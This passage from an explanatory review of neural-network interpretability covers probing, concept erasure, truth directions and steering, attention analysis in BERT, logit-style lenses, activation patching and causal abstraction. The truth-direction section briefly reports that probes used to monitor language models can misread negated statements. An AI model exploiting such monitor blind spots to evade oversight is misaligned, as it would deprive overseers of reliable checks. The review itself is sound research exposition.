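$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property in bits, $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty left for an ideal observer who knows the activation, and $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty left with a particular probe $q$. If the uncertainty is 4 bits and a probe reduces it to 0.5, the activations contain at least 3.5 bits of information about the property. A better probe that reduces it to 0.3 raises this bound to 3.7. On this view, researchers should always use the best probe they can train, and there is no difference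 between a probe that finds linguistic structure and one that learns the task.

By the same reasoning, BERT's activations contain no more information about grammar than the sentence itself, because BERT computes them from the sentence and processing can't add information. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that probing may not be well grounded, and that researchers need a formal definition of how easy a property is to extract. They also compared BERT, in eleven languages, with word vectors that ignore context. BERT's activations yielded more information about parts of speech in only five of the languages. They yielded more about the type of grammatical link between words in all eleven, but by at most 12 per cent.

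Alain and Bengio noted in 2016 that linear probes do better on later layers of an image classifier, even though each layer has at most as much information as the one before. To illustrate, they compared a photograph of a lion with a printout of its image file in hexadecimal. The printout contains at least as much information, but a person could recognize the lion quickly enough to react only from the photograph.

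Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offered a way to measure this ease. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. A label to which a shared probe gives a probability of 0.9 costs 0.15 bits, and one with a probability of 0.01 costs 6.6. Alice sends a first small block without a probe. Both then train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue to the end. The total is

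$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

where $K$ is the number of possible labels, $t_i$ is the number of labels sent after block $i$, $S$ is the number of blocks, and $\theta_i$ are the probe's weights after training on the first $t_i$ labels. A property that a probe can learn from few examples gets a short code, while one that it must memorize word by word gets a long one. (A second version also counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, and gave similar results.)

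On ELMo's first layer, a large probe scored 97.5 per cent on real part-of-speech tags and 91.9 per cent on random ones. The code lengths were much further apart, at 96 and 515 kilobits. On the word embeddings below that layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3 per cent) than on the real ones (93.7 per cent), but the random tags still had a longer code, at 302 kilobits against 173. The code lengths were also stable across ten sizes and designs of probe, so researchers do not have to search for a selective probe.

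### Removing what a probe finds

A probe may recover a property that plays no part in the model's task. In 2020, Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data where a property such as verb tense could not help with the answer. Probes still recovered the property with accuracy well above chance, in some cases even when its values were random noise. Much of this information came from the pretrained word embeddings.

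One way to test whether a model uses a property is to delete it from the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues published in 2020, trains a linear probe with weights $w$ and removes everything that lies along its direction:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

If $w$ is (0.6, 0.8) and the activation $h$ is (2, 1), then $w \cdot h$ is 2, and subtracting $2w$ from $h$ gives the new activation (0.8, −0.6). After this step, every activation has a dot product of 0 with $w$, so this probe gives the same answer for all of them. Another linear probe may still succeed by using a different direction, so INLP repeats the step until linear probes fail.

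Also in 2020, Yanai Elazar, Ravfogel, Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg used INLP to delete grammatical properties from BERT's activations, then measured how well BERT could still predict words. They called this amnesic probing. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. Deleting part-of-speech information made BERT's predictions much worse, but deleting phrase boundaries made little difference. The damage from deleting a property did not correlate with how accurately a probe could read it, so probe accuracy was a poor guide to which properties BERT used.

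Deletion can remove too much or too little. If most plural subjects in the data occur in long sentences, a probe for plurals may learn a direction that mixes number with length, and projecting it out damages both. Abhinav Kumar and colleagues argued in 2022 that this can happen even under favourable conditions. INLP may also delete many directions before linear probes fail. LEACE, which Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, calculates the smallest change that makes the average activation the same for every value of the property. They proved that linear probes trained with a standard loss can do no better than ignoring the activations exactly when these averages are equal. They also found that removing part-of-speech information from every layer of large language models made prediction much worse, while removing random directions had almost no effect.

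LEACE can leave nonlinear information about a property in the activations. If nouns have an activation of −2 or 2 equally often and verbs always have 0, both averages are 0, so LEACE changes nothing, but a probe that squares the activation can tell them apart. If a model's behaviour stays the same after linear removal, the model may still be using the property in a nonlinear form.

### Directions for truth

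Interest in probes returned when researchers began to look for concepts such as truth in large language models. Labelled examples are a problem here, because people may not know the answers to the questions that matter most. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues at Berkeley proposed contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels. It turns each question into two statements, one answering yes and one answering no, and looks for a direction whose probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ for the two statements are consistent and confident:

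$$\big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The second term penalizes answering 0.5 to everything, which would be perfectly consistent but would give a loss of 0.25. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly.

But Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in 2023 that arbitrary features, not only truth, can satisfy the same formula. When they ended each prompt with a randomly chosen word, "banana" or "shed", the method often separated the prompts by this word instead of by the correct answer. A similar concern motivates control tasks, since a procedure that would work equally well for a random property can't by itself show which property it has found.

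In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark collected simple statements labelled true or false, such as claims about which country a city is in, and found that LLaMA models' activations for the true and false statements separated along a line. Their probe direction was the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. It transferred between topics about as well as directions from more elaborate probes. When they added this direction to the activations for false statements, or subtracted it from those for true ones, the model tended to treat false statements as true and true ones as false. The difference of averages had a larger effect than the direction from logistic regression, although both classified well, so accuracy again did not show which direction had more influence on the model's output.

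Andy Zou and colleagues (2023) generalized this approach under the name representation engineering. They ran a model on pairs of prompts that differ in a concept, such as instructions to be honest or dishonest, and took the main direction of difference between the activations. Projecting a new activation onto this direction $v$ reads the concept, and adding a multiple of it steers the model:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

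Steering towards honesty improved the models' answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Kenneth Li and colleagues at Harvard, who steered only selected attention heads, reported that one model's share of truthful answers rose from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent.

These interventions partly answer the objection about unused information, because they show that the direction can change the output. But a large $\alpha$ may push activations far outside their normal range, and the model may never use the direction that way on its own. A direction for honesty may also capture other differences between the prompts, such as tone.

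### The old objections, tested again

One of the oldest checks on probes is to repeat them on a model with random weights, and truth directions pass it clearly. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained four kinds of probe on statements about classes of animals, using the twelfth layer of Llama-3.1-8B. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All four probes scored 1.0 on the trained model and between 0.50 and 0.58 with random weights. Part-of-speech probes had done almost as well on untrained layers as on trained ones, probably because knowing the word is usually enough to identify its part of speech. Judging whether a shark is a fish also requires facts that random weights do not contain.

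This shows that the probes depend on what the model learned in training, but it doesn't show that they detect truth. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, reported in 2023 that probes trained on plain statements failed on statements containing "not". *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) repeated this test at every layer. Probes trained on the simplest facts were almost perfect on new facts of the same kind from layer 4 onwards. On the negated versions, the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning that they consistently classified true statements as false and vice versa. In the middle layers, they classified both plain and negated statements well.

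A score near 0 is more informative than one near 0.5, because the probe must be detecting something systematic. The early direction may record whether two things belong together. "Paris" and "France" match in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", but only the first is true. A researcher who tested only statements without negation would have had no reason to avoid layer 4. The same risk applies to the probes that AI laboratories now use to monitor their models.

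Researchers have also adapted control tasks to new subjects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on activations from the steps of a model's written reasoning to predict which activations would succeed when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognizing position alone. One control therefore gave every activation at a position the same random label, much as Hewitt and Liang had done for words. Another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, so that position could not distinguish successes from failures among them. All 50 main probes beat this second control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, so they were using more than position.

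## What researchers learned by studying BERT

BERT is a transformer that Google released in October 2018. It reads a whole passage at once, so its attention heads can use tokens on both sides of a given token. Most current language models are instead decoder-only, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. Google first trained BERT to fill in hidden words and to tell whether two passages had been next to each other in the original text. Users then trained it further on their own tasks, such as classifying reviews. The base version has 110 million weights and 12 layers with 12 heads each, and the large version has 24 layers.

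BERT beat earlier models on many language tests, anyone could download it, and a university group could afford to run it, but nobody could say why it worked so well. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) reviewed more than 150 studies of BERT and noted that most examined what information it contains and far fewer what information it uses. For example, probes recover a lot of grammatical information from BERT's activations, yet in one study its predictions did not change when the researcher shuffled the words or removed subjects and objects.

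### Which layers carry grammar and meaning

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, froze BERT's weights and trained probes for eight tasks, from parts of speech to coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). They gave each probe one more layer at a time and recorded the gain in its score, $\Delta^{(\ell)}$. The average layer, weighted by these gains, is

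$$\bar{E} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

If layers 1, 2 and 3 add 6, 3 and 1 points, the average layer, weighted by points, is (6×1 + 3×2 + 1×3)/10 = 1.5. In BERT, parts of speech came earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical links, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. Older language software ran separate programs for these tasks in much the same order.

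The order held only on average. In a sentence beginning "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", probes on the early layers labelled Toronto a place. They switched to "organization" only after the probes for semantic roles had identified Toronto as the one being beaten.

Later studies weakened the claim. Rogers and colleagues report that another group, using different tasks, found parts of speech easiest to read in the middle layers rather than the early ones. *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (2021) identified a confounder, the amount of text a task requires. Coreference often links distant words, while a word's neighbours usually determine its part of speech. The researchers could put seven tasks into 196 different orders by changing the mix of short and long examples. The published order therefore depends on the test data as well as the model.

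BERT's middle layers were the most useful for other tasks, and its last layers were specialized for predicting hidden words. This coarser finding has lasted better. In 2025, Oscar Skean and colleagues reported that the middle layers of newer models, including decoder-only ones, also often give better features than the last layer.

### Heads that follow grammar and heads that do nothing

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) treated each of BERT-base's 144 attention heads as a ready-made classifier. For every word, it took the other word that received the most attention as the head's prediction, then checked that prediction against hand-made parse trees. The baseline always picked the word at a fixed distance, such as the next word.

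| From | To | Best head | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner ("the") | its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object | its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Subject | its verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun used as a modifier | the main noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Any word | the word it depends on | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Some heads follow one grammatical relation closely, but no head parses whole sentences. A probe that combined all the heads' attention weights with word vectors identified 77 per cent of the links correctly. The figures for individual heads do not apply to decoder-only models, where heads can't attend to later tokens. For example, a head in such a model cannot attend from "the" to its noun, which usually comes after it.

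Clark and colleagues also found that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separator, a token that marks the end of each passage, compared with about 1/64 if attention had been spread evenly. They suggested that a head attends to the separator when the head's function doesn't apply to the current word. For instance, in the direct-object head, words other than nouns mostly attended to the separator. Gradients supported this explanation by showing that, from layer 5 onwards, changing the attention to the separator hardly affected BERT's output.

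This finding does hold for decoder-only models. In 2023, Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues found that such models direct a great deal of attention to the first token, whatever that token is, and called it an attention sink. The softmax forces a head's weights to sum to one, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to must still assign its weight to some token. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) finds the same problem in a simplified mathematical model, where heads that miss the relevant token attend to irrelevant ones. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in 2025, add a learned constant to the softmax's denominator, which lets the weights sum to less than one. If two tokens each contribute 1 to the denominator and the constant is 8, each token gets a weight of 0.1, and the other 0.8 is not assigned to any token.

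### Whether attention explains a prediction

Many researchers had presented attention weights as explanations of a model's predictions, highlighting the words with the largest weights. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether the weights do explain predictions, using recurrent networks with one attention layer. They reasoned that if they do, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

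Attention weights did not reliably agree with gradients, and changing the weights did not reliably change the output. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37. In one negative review, the network attended mainly to the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found other weights that favoured "was" and left the output at 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

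Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence on correlations but raised several objections to the alternative weights:

- A trained part of the network computes the weights. Jain and Wallace had replaced them by hand, separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the replacements.
- A second set of weights with the same output shows that the first is not the only possible explanation. It can still be *an* explanation. An average review has 179 tokens and the output is one number, so many weightings will give the same result.
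- Some of the tasks did not need attention. On one set of news articles, a network with equal weights scored 0.960, compared with 0.964 for learned weights (on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect).
- Weights also vary between training runs, and on some medical records they varied so much that the differences Jain and Wallace found looked less remarkable.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to imitate the original predictions with different attention weights. They succeeded, but the weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found. They also gave fixed attention weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately. On records of possible diabetes patients, this network scored 0.753 with the original weights, 0.503 with the alternative weights and 0.404 with equal weights. But on anaemia records, the alternative weights did as well as the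 originals.

This test shows that attention weights contain information about which words matter for the task, but not that the original network relied on those words. In a recurrent network, the activation at "was" also carries information from "waste", so moving attention between them may change little. This fits Jain and Wallace's own finding that attention agreed much better with gradients in networks that did not mix information between words. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommends saliency methods instead for finding the important input words, though these have their own problems.

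Attention weights also leave out the size of the vector a head moves. In a transformer, position $j$ contributes $A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$ to position $i$, and Goro Kobayashi and colleagues proposed in 2020 to measure the length of this vector instead of the weight $A_{ij}$. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 contributes 0.5. By this measure, BERT's special tokens contribute much less, which supports the idea that attending to them lets a head do nothing. The measure still describes only one head in one layer. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that mechanistic interpretability researchers still present attention patterns as saliency maps, but more often confirm them with interventions.

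### How many heads a model needs

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* examined a translation model with 48 heads in its encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. The researchers multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_i$ and continued training with a penalty on open gates:

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_i P(g_i \neq 0)$$

Removing 38 of the 48 heads lowered translation quality by only 0.15 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale of overlap with human translations. On film subtitles, four heads were enough to stay within 0.25 points of the full model's score. Heads that attended to a neighbouring word or followed a grammatical relation were removed last. But as the number of heads shrank, some that had tracked neighbours began to track grammar as well, so a head's role in a pruned model can differ from its role in the original.

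Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads without further training. Of the 96 encoder heads in their translation model, only eight changed the score significantly when removed alone, and removing four of those improved it. To remove many at once, they ranked heads by

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\,\mathrm{Att}_h(x)^{T}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial\, \mathrm{Att}_h(x)}\right|$$

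where $\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$ is the head's output and $\mathcal{L}$ the model's error. This is gradient times input, applied to a head instead of a pixel. They could remove about 20 per cent of the translation model's heads and 40 per cent of BERT's before performance dropped sharply. The much higher figure in the other study probably owes a lot to the extra training, which let the remaining heads take over.

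A head may contribute to the model's output even if removing it has no noticeable effect, since another head may supply the same information. It is also unclear whether the important heads are the ones people can interpret. Rogers and colleagues cite a study of BERT in which most heads that remained after pruning had no pattern with an obvious linguistic meaning, the opposite of the result for translation.

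Specialization and redundancy both appear in newer models. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites work by Andrew Nam and colleagues, who trained gates for attention heads in Llama 3 models. They found that some heads help with a task and others interfere, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* analyzes a simplified model with a modified softmax, in which the number of removable heads is roughly the total number of heads minus the number of hidden features. With eight heads and three features, about five heads could be removed.

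### From single heads to induction heads

The BERT studies mostly described where one head attends. The work on induction heads explained how two heads cooperate to continue a repeated pattern. Given "A B … A", a model predicts B as follows:

1. A head in an early layer attends to the previous token at every position, and so adds a record of A to the position of B.
2. At the second A, the induction head in a later layer searches for a position whose record matches A, and finds B.
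3. The induction head copies B's identity to the current position, which raises B's logit.

Clark and colleagues had already found heads like the one in step 1. Four heads in BERT put more than half of their attention on the previous token. On its own, such a head seems to do no more than record the previous token, and its purpose becomes clear only from how a later head uses that record.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, studied decoder-only models throughout training. Induction heads formed early and fairly suddenly, just as the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later tokens. Removing these heads from small models greatly reduced this ability. For large models, the evidence linking the heads to the ability was mainly that the two changes happened together. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) trained a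 small two-layer model on a harder task, and the model's four heads formed two pairs with different roles.

### MLP layers as memories

In 2020, Mor Geva and colleagues proposed a way to read the MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of the weights in a transformer's layers. Without constants, an MLP layer computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $f$ is the activation function, $k_i$ contains the incoming weights of neuron $i$ and $v_i$ its outgoing weights. Geva and colleagues called $k_i$ a key and $v_i$ a value. The key responds to a pattern in the text, and the neuron then adds its value to the residual stream in proportion to the response.

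They tested this on a decoder-only model with 16 layers. For 160 randomly chosen keys, people read the 25 text openings that most activated each key. They found at least one shared pattern for every key, with an average of 3.6. Lower layers responded more to wording and upper layers more to topic. However, annotators in Bolukbasi and colleagues' BERT study also found patterns for random directions, which weakens this evidence.

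Geva and colleagues read the values by multiplying them by the output embeddings, which ranks the tokens in the vocabulary. In the upper layers, a value's top token matched the token that followed the text that most strongly activated its key up to 3.5 per cent of the time, which is far above chance but still rare. In at least 68 per cent of cases, a layer's combined output favoured a token that none of its active values ranked first. A single neuron therefore seldom determines the layer's prediction, which comes from adding many values together.

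### Reading intermediate layers through the vocabulary

The logit lens, by the blogger nostalgebraist, does the same with the whole residual stream $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{norm}$ is the final layer normalization and $W_U$ turns the stream into logits. In GPT-2, the result often looked like a rough guess at the next token that improved from layer to layer. But the lens assumes that every layer represents tokens in the same directions as the final layer. Suppose "cat" lies along (1, 0) in layer 10, later layers turn this into (0, 1), and the column of $W_U$ for "cat" is (0, 1). The logit lens then gives "cat" a logit of 0 at layer 10, even though the stream already represents "cat" there.

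Nora Belrose and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with the tuned lens, which trains a linear map and a constant for each layer so that the result matches the model's final output. It gave better predictions and worked on models where the logit lens failed. Like any probe, though, it may use information that the model does not.

Anthropic researchers built directly on the logit lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues published in July 2026. They call their method, the Jacobian lens, "a principled refinement of the logit lens". It replaces $h_\ell$ in the formula with $J_\ell h_\ell$, where

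$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ records how a small change at position $t$ in layer $\ell$ affects the final stream at that position and all later ones, averaged over a thousand texts. In the example above, it would turn (1, 0) into (0, 1) and recover "cat". If $J_\ell$ left its input unchanged, the result would be the logit lens. The tuned lens uses a map trained to match the model's output, while $J_\ell$ measures the average effect of small changes.

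When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" in intermediate layers, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. The readings were mostly noise in the first third of the model and showed the next token in the last few layers. The last-layer result resembles the earlier finding that BERT's last layers specialize in its training task, but the readings don't show whether the model processes grammar before meaning.

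Saphra and Wiegreffe report that critics faulted the logit lens for giving a largely incomplete causal explanation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also changed the activations that their lens reads. Anthropic reports that when these representations were suppressed, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts but lost more complex abilities. In its basic form, Gurnee and colleagues' lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. Because it relies on an average over many texts, it may also miss what an activation does in one particular text.

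## Causal mediation and causal abstraction

Most of the BERT studies described what a model's parts attend to or contain. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) changed the parts and measured the effect on the output. The method comes from causal inference and splits an effect according to the path it takes. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which affects the disease too. The aspirin is then a mediator. In a language model, a change to the prompt corresponds to the drug, and a neuron or attention head corresponds to the aspirin.

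### Direct and indirect effects

Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2 models. In their example, after "The nurse said that", one model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5 and 2.4 per cent, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect of changing "nurse" to "man" is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

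To find out how much of an effect passes through one component, they mixed the two runs. Write $y_{a,b}$ for the ratio when the prompt contains word $a$ but the component has the activation it would have with word $b$. The total, direct and indirect effects are

$$TE = \frac{y_{\text{man},\text{man}}}{y_{\text{nurse},\text{nurse}}} - 1, \qquad NDE = \frac{y_{\text{man},\text{nurse}}}{y_{\text{nurse},\text{nurse}}} - 1, \qquad NIE = \frac{y_{\text{nurse},\text{man}}}{y_{\text{nurse},\text{nurse}}} - 1$$

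The direct effect is the change in output when the prompt changes but the component keeps its old activation. The indirect effect is the change in output when the prompt stays the same and only the component's activation changes. If giving one neuron its "man" activation raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28, the neuron's indirect effect would be 1.

Across 2,873 sentences about professions, the average total effect was 112.3 for GPT-2 small and 0.12 for the same model with random weights, so nearly all of the effect came from training. Swapping about 4 per cent of the neurons together was enough to reproduce the total effect. More than half of these neurons were in the word embeddings or the first layer. Swapping all the embedding values at the profession's position is the same as changing the word, which makes this result less surprising.

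The indirect effects of single neurons added up to only 4.0, compared with 112.3 for all neurons together. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons amplify each other's effects. Part of the gap may arise because the effect is measured with a ratio, and contributions that add in the logits multiply in a ratio. For example, ten neurons that each double the ratio each have an effect of 1 separately, for a total of 10, but together they multiply the ratio by 1,024, an effect of 1,023. However, Vig and colleagues report that their results were robust to the choice of measure.

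To test attention heads, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming", and then changed "she" to "he". In GPT-2 small, swapping the attention weights of ten heads had as much effect as swapping those of all 144. The first six of these heads were in layers 4 and 5. The heads worked mostly independently, unlike the neurons. Across the GPT-2 models, the sum of their separate effects differed from their joint effect by at most 11.3 per cent.

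An indirect effect includes the effects of every difference that the change to the prompt introduces. "Man" is male by definition, so a neuron that only passes on the grammatical gender of the subject will also have a large indirect effect. The experiment on professions therefore locates where GPT-2 carries information about gender in general, not only where it stores a stereotype about nurses.

### Activation patching

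The indirect effect is the result of activation patching, which researchers have since applied to many other behaviours:

1. Run the model on a source input and store the activation of one component.
2. Run the model on a base input, but replace the component's activation with the stored one.
3. Let the rest of the network run, and compare the output with that of the ordinary base run.

The replacement comes from a real input, but combining it with the unpatched rest of the network may produce an unusual state. The source input also determines what the experiment tests. "The man said that" differs from "The nurse said that" in profession as well as gender, so a neuron that represents medical work could also show an effect.

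Causal tracing, one of several variants of the method, corrupts the input with noise and restores single activations. Patching every component separately requires many runs, so some researchers estimate the effects from gradients instead.

### From components to algorithms

A large indirect effect shows that a component matters but not what it computes. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed testing a complete hypothesis about the computation. They took their definition of abstraction from Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern, who defined in 2019 when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. In their "constructive abstraction", each variable of the simple model corresponds to its own group of variables in the detailed one, and intervening on the variable has the same effect as the matching intervention on the group. Some detailed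 variables may belong to no group.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it first computes $x + y$, stores the result at some location $L$, and then adds $z$. For the base input (1, 2, 3) the output is 6. The source input is (4, 5, 6), for which $x + y$ is 9. In the algorithm, replacing the base value of $x + y$ with 9 gives 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher then patches location $L$ in the network from the source run into the base run. If the hypothesis is right, the network should also output 12. More generally, the test is whether

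$$N^{L \leftarrow s}(b) = A^{V \leftarrow s}(b)$$

for every base $b$ and source $s$. Here $N$ is the network, $A$ the algorithm and $V$ its variable, and the arrow means that the location or variable takes its value from the run on $s$. Activation patching used for this comparison is called an interchange intervention.

One pair of inputs is not enough. The base and source in this example differ by 3 in every position, so a network that stored $y + z$ at $L$ would also output 12. A second source, (4, 5, 9), separates the two hypotheses:

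| Stored at location L | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 12 |
| y + z | 12 | 15 |
| x only | 9 | 9 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| x and y, not yet added | 12 | 12 |

The last row shows a limit of the method. If the location holds $x$ and $y$ separately and a later layer adds them, every swap of the whole location still gives the predicted output. Passing the test therefore shows that the location determines $x + y$ and that the rest of the network uses it accordingly, but not that the addition has already happened there.

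Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that predict whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences combined quantifiers, negation and modifiers, as in "every silly professor sells not every book". A known tree-shaped algorithm produced the correct labels. A BERT model reached 88.5 per cent accuracy on new sentences, while an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, reached 46.3 per cent. The researchers wanted to know whether BERT did better because it had learned something like the algorithm.

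For each variable in the tree, they took 1,000 examples that the network classified correctly and performed all one million swaps at each candidate location. They then looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap matched the algorithm. They required at least one swap in the set to change the answer, because a location with no effect would otherwise pass whenever the answer should stay the same. For almost every variable, the sets were much larger for BERT than for the LSTM. This only partly supports the explanation, because they tested each variable separately instead of the whole tree and selected the sets for their agreement with the algorithm.

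They also trained probes at the same locations. The probes could decode the relation between the two sentences' objects almost everywhere, even after subtracting accuracy on a control task, but interchange interventions succeeded at only a few locations. This is direct evidence that a network can contain information in many places and use it in only a few.

Later work usually reports a simpler score, interchange intervention accuracy. It is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same output as the algorithm:

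$$IIA = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[N^{L \leftarrow s_i}(b_i) = A^{V \leftarrow s_i}(b_i)\big]$$

If 900 of 1,000 swaps match, the score is 90 per cent. Whether a score is good depends on the test pairs. If the answer should stay the same in 70 per cent of them, a location the network never uses can score 70 per cent.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses the same comparison for training. To build a chosen algorithm's structure into a network, the method adjusts the network's weights until its outputs after swaps match the algorithm's.

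### Distributed alignment search

Swapping whole units fails if a network spreads a variable over many units that also carry other information. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), by Geiger, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for directions instead. DAS learns a rotation of the layer's axes and swaps the values along some of the new axes. With one axis $v$ of length 1, the patched activation is

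$$h' = h_b + (v \cdot h_s - v \cdot h_b)\, v$$

where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the base and source activations. Suppose $v$ is (0.6, 0.8), the base activation is (2, 1) and the source activation is (10, 0). Their values along $v$ are 2 and 6, so the patch adds 4 times $v$ and gives (4.4, 4.2). Its value along $v$ is now 6, as in the source. At right angles to $v$, it keeps the base's value of −1.

The network's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the rotation so that the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. The researchers then measure interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs.

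The first test of DAS used small networks that received two pairs of objects and had to decide whether the objects matched within both pairs or within neither. DAS found a perfect match with an algorithm that first computes whether the objects in each pair are equal. In a language task, it also found a perfect match for a variable recording whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "animal". But this representation consisted of separate representations of the two words, from which the relation could be computed, much like the unadded $x$ and $y$ in the last row of the table.

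*Interpretability at Scale* (2023), by Wu, Geiger and colleagues, applied the method to Alpaca, a model with seven billion weights that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. The task was to say whether an amount lay between two bounds. One hypothesis was that Alpaca computes two true-or-false variables, one for each bound, and answers yes if both are true. Swaps can test this. Suppose the base asks whether 5 lies between 2 and 4, and the source asks whether 3 lies between 6 and 8. Both answers are no, but the base passes its lower bound and the source passes its upper bound. If the hypothesis is right, moving the upper-bound variable from the source to the base should change the base's answer to yes.

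The researchers found that Alpaca's behaviour fitted the two-variable algorithm, and that the alignment held when they changed the inputs and instructions. The original DAS needs a fixed number of dimensions for each variable, and trying every possible number would be slow in Alpaca because each layer has 4,096 dimensions. They therefore modified DAS to learn the number together with the rotation, and called this version Boundless DAS.

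### Dormant pathways

DAS searches for directions that change the output in the desired way, and it may find some that the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda, showed how this can happen. Suppose a layer has two units:

- The first is −1 on the base input and 1 on the source input, but no later layer reads it.
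- The second affects the output, but it is 0 on both inputs, so it is dormant.

Patching the first unit has no effect on the output. Patching the second has no effect either, because it replaces 0 with 0. But patching along the direction halfway between them, (0.71, 0.71), changes the output. The base and source have values of −0.71 and 0.71 along this direction, so the patch moves the base activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), which activates the second unit. A researcher might conclude that the layer passes the variable on along this direction, although the layer passes nothing on in normal use.

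In this example, patching the entire layer gives (1, 0) and leaves the output unchanged. A direction is therefore suspicious if patching it has a large effect but patching the whole layer has none.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that the definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. A model may well store a variable along a direction that later layers use only in part. For example, if a variable sets two units to the same value and the next layer uses only the first, the variable's natural direction still includes both. Wu and colleagues also attributed the illusions observed in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The two sides later disagreed less, and the conference version of the illusion paper lists Geiger as an author.

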